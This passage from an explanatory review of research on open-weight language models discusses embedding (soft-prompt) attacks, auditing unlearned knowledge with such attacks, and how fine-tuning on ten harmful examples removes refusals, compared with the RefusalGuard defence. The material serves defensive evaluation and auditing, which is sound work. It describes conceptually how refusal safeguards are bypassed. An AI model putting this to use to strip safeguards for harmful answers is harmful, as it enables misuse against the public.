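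Easley and Farquhar limited the strength of these embedding attacks in two ways. They varied the share of numbers in each embedding that the attacker could change, from one in 32 to all of them, and they ignored any component of the gradient below a small threshold. For the results in the table, the attacker could change every number, but the threshold still applied. Easley and Farquhar call the threshold essential because without it the attacks nearly always succeeded against every defence.

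A real attacker has no reason to apply such a threshold. It could also favour a defence that merely makes gradients smaller, since more of them would be ignored even if an attacker could still obtain harmful answers. The threshold for the 2-billion-weight model was five times as high as for Gemma 2 9B, so the 9.6% doesn't show that small models are easier to protect. The figures are best used to compare defences on the same model, not to estimate how often someone who had downloaded the model would fail.

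### Questioning a model about what it was trained to forget

Because defences can't reliably stop embedding attacks, auditors can use these attacks to test whether a model has lost the knowledge its developer claims to have removed or has only stopped expressing it. Schwinn and colleagues ran their Harry Potter test for this purpose. Ordinary soft prompts raised the share of correct answers from 3.6% to as much as 25.5%, compared with 34.5% for the original model.

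The best result, 30.9%, came from also reading the model's intermediate layers. Applying the unembedding matrix to these layers can reveal an answer that later layers suppress. The last layer still gave the most correct answers, and the first 16 layers gave none. The longest soft prompts again did worse, recovering at most 25.5%.

A soft prompt can hold a lot of information, so an auditor has to check that the answers come from the model rather than the prompt. Schwinn and colleagues wrote target openings that did not contain the answers. They also optimised one soft prompt on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest, where it recovered 28.6%. The prompt couldn't have stored those answers, because the optimisation didn't use those questions.

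Sampling 100 replies to each question without a soft prompt was simpler and did almost as well, producing at least one correct answer for 27.8% of the questions. Sampling and soft prompts together reached 38.2%, more than the original model's score. But the original model answered each question only once, so the attacked model didn't necessarily contain more knowledge. Much of the apparent recovery may come from asking each question many times.

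An audit also needs a model that never learned the material, to show how many correct answers come from guessing. Easley and Farquhar found that Gemma 2 9B could answer more than 63% of TOFU's multiple-choice questions without having learned the invented facts they test, because the wording gave the answers away. They removed those questions before testing their method. Schwinn and colleagues used free-text answers for TOFU, which are harder to guess.

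With these controls, a correct answer is good evidence that the knowledge survived, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it is gone, since a better attack might succeed. In their own unlearning experiment, Easley and Farquhar used LIRA to lower Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 58% to 37%, where guessing would give 25%. They warn that the training may have left the knowledge in the model and only stopped the model from expressing it.

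### What else someone with the weights can do

The practical importance of embedding attacks depends on how capable open-weight models are. Schwinn and colleagues noted that an open model, Mixtral 8x7B, ranked seventh on a public leaderboard of chat models in January 2024, and argued that the potential for misuse grows as such models improve. That ranking is too old to show how far open models trail closed ones in 2026, and a general ranking is weak evidence of any particular dangerous skill.

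Anyone with the weights can ignore a prompt-based defence such as DRO or retrain the model, and retraining can take very little data. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples. Attacks then succeeded on 67.5% to 75% of requests across three test sets. The hidden states of harmful requests had moved away from the refusal directions, and the directions had also shifted.

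Fine-tuning has an advantage for attackers because it changes the model permanently. The model then answers ordinary text in any chat program, while a soft prompt needs software that accepts embeddings. Embedding attacks use less memory. They also suit an audit better, because fine-tuning on examples could teach the model the information the auditor is looking for.

RefusalGuard is a fine-tuning method that tries to preserve refusals. It penalises changes to hidden states that lie within the refusal cone and does not penalise other changes. DRO's regulariser does the opposite. In the earlier example, where refusal depended on the first two of three dimensions and a hidden state moved by (0.8, 0.4, 3), DRO penalised the movement of 3 in the third dimension, whereas RefusalGuard would penalise the movement in the first two, by 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.8.

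After fine-tuning with RefusalGuard on the same ten harmful examples, attack success was between 0.9% and 3%. The models also learned less. On school maths problems, Gemma scored 60.4%, compared with 70.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, and Llama scored 67.0%, compared with 76.0%.

The low success rates may understate how often the attacks worked. A column in the same table appears to give the share of replies with the highest harmfulness score. For RefusalGuard, that share ranges from 21% to 35%, although at least 97% of replies count as refusals. Perhaps the models sometimes refused and then answered anyway, or perhaps the grader scored the harmful request instead of the reply. The mismatch makes it hard to say how safe the models were.

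Even if the lower figures are right, RefusalGuard works only if the person doing the fine-tuning chooses to use it. It could help a company that wants to adapt an open model without accidentally weakening its refusals. Someone who wants harmful answers would use ordinary fine-tuning, and Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that LIRA doesn't prevent this either.
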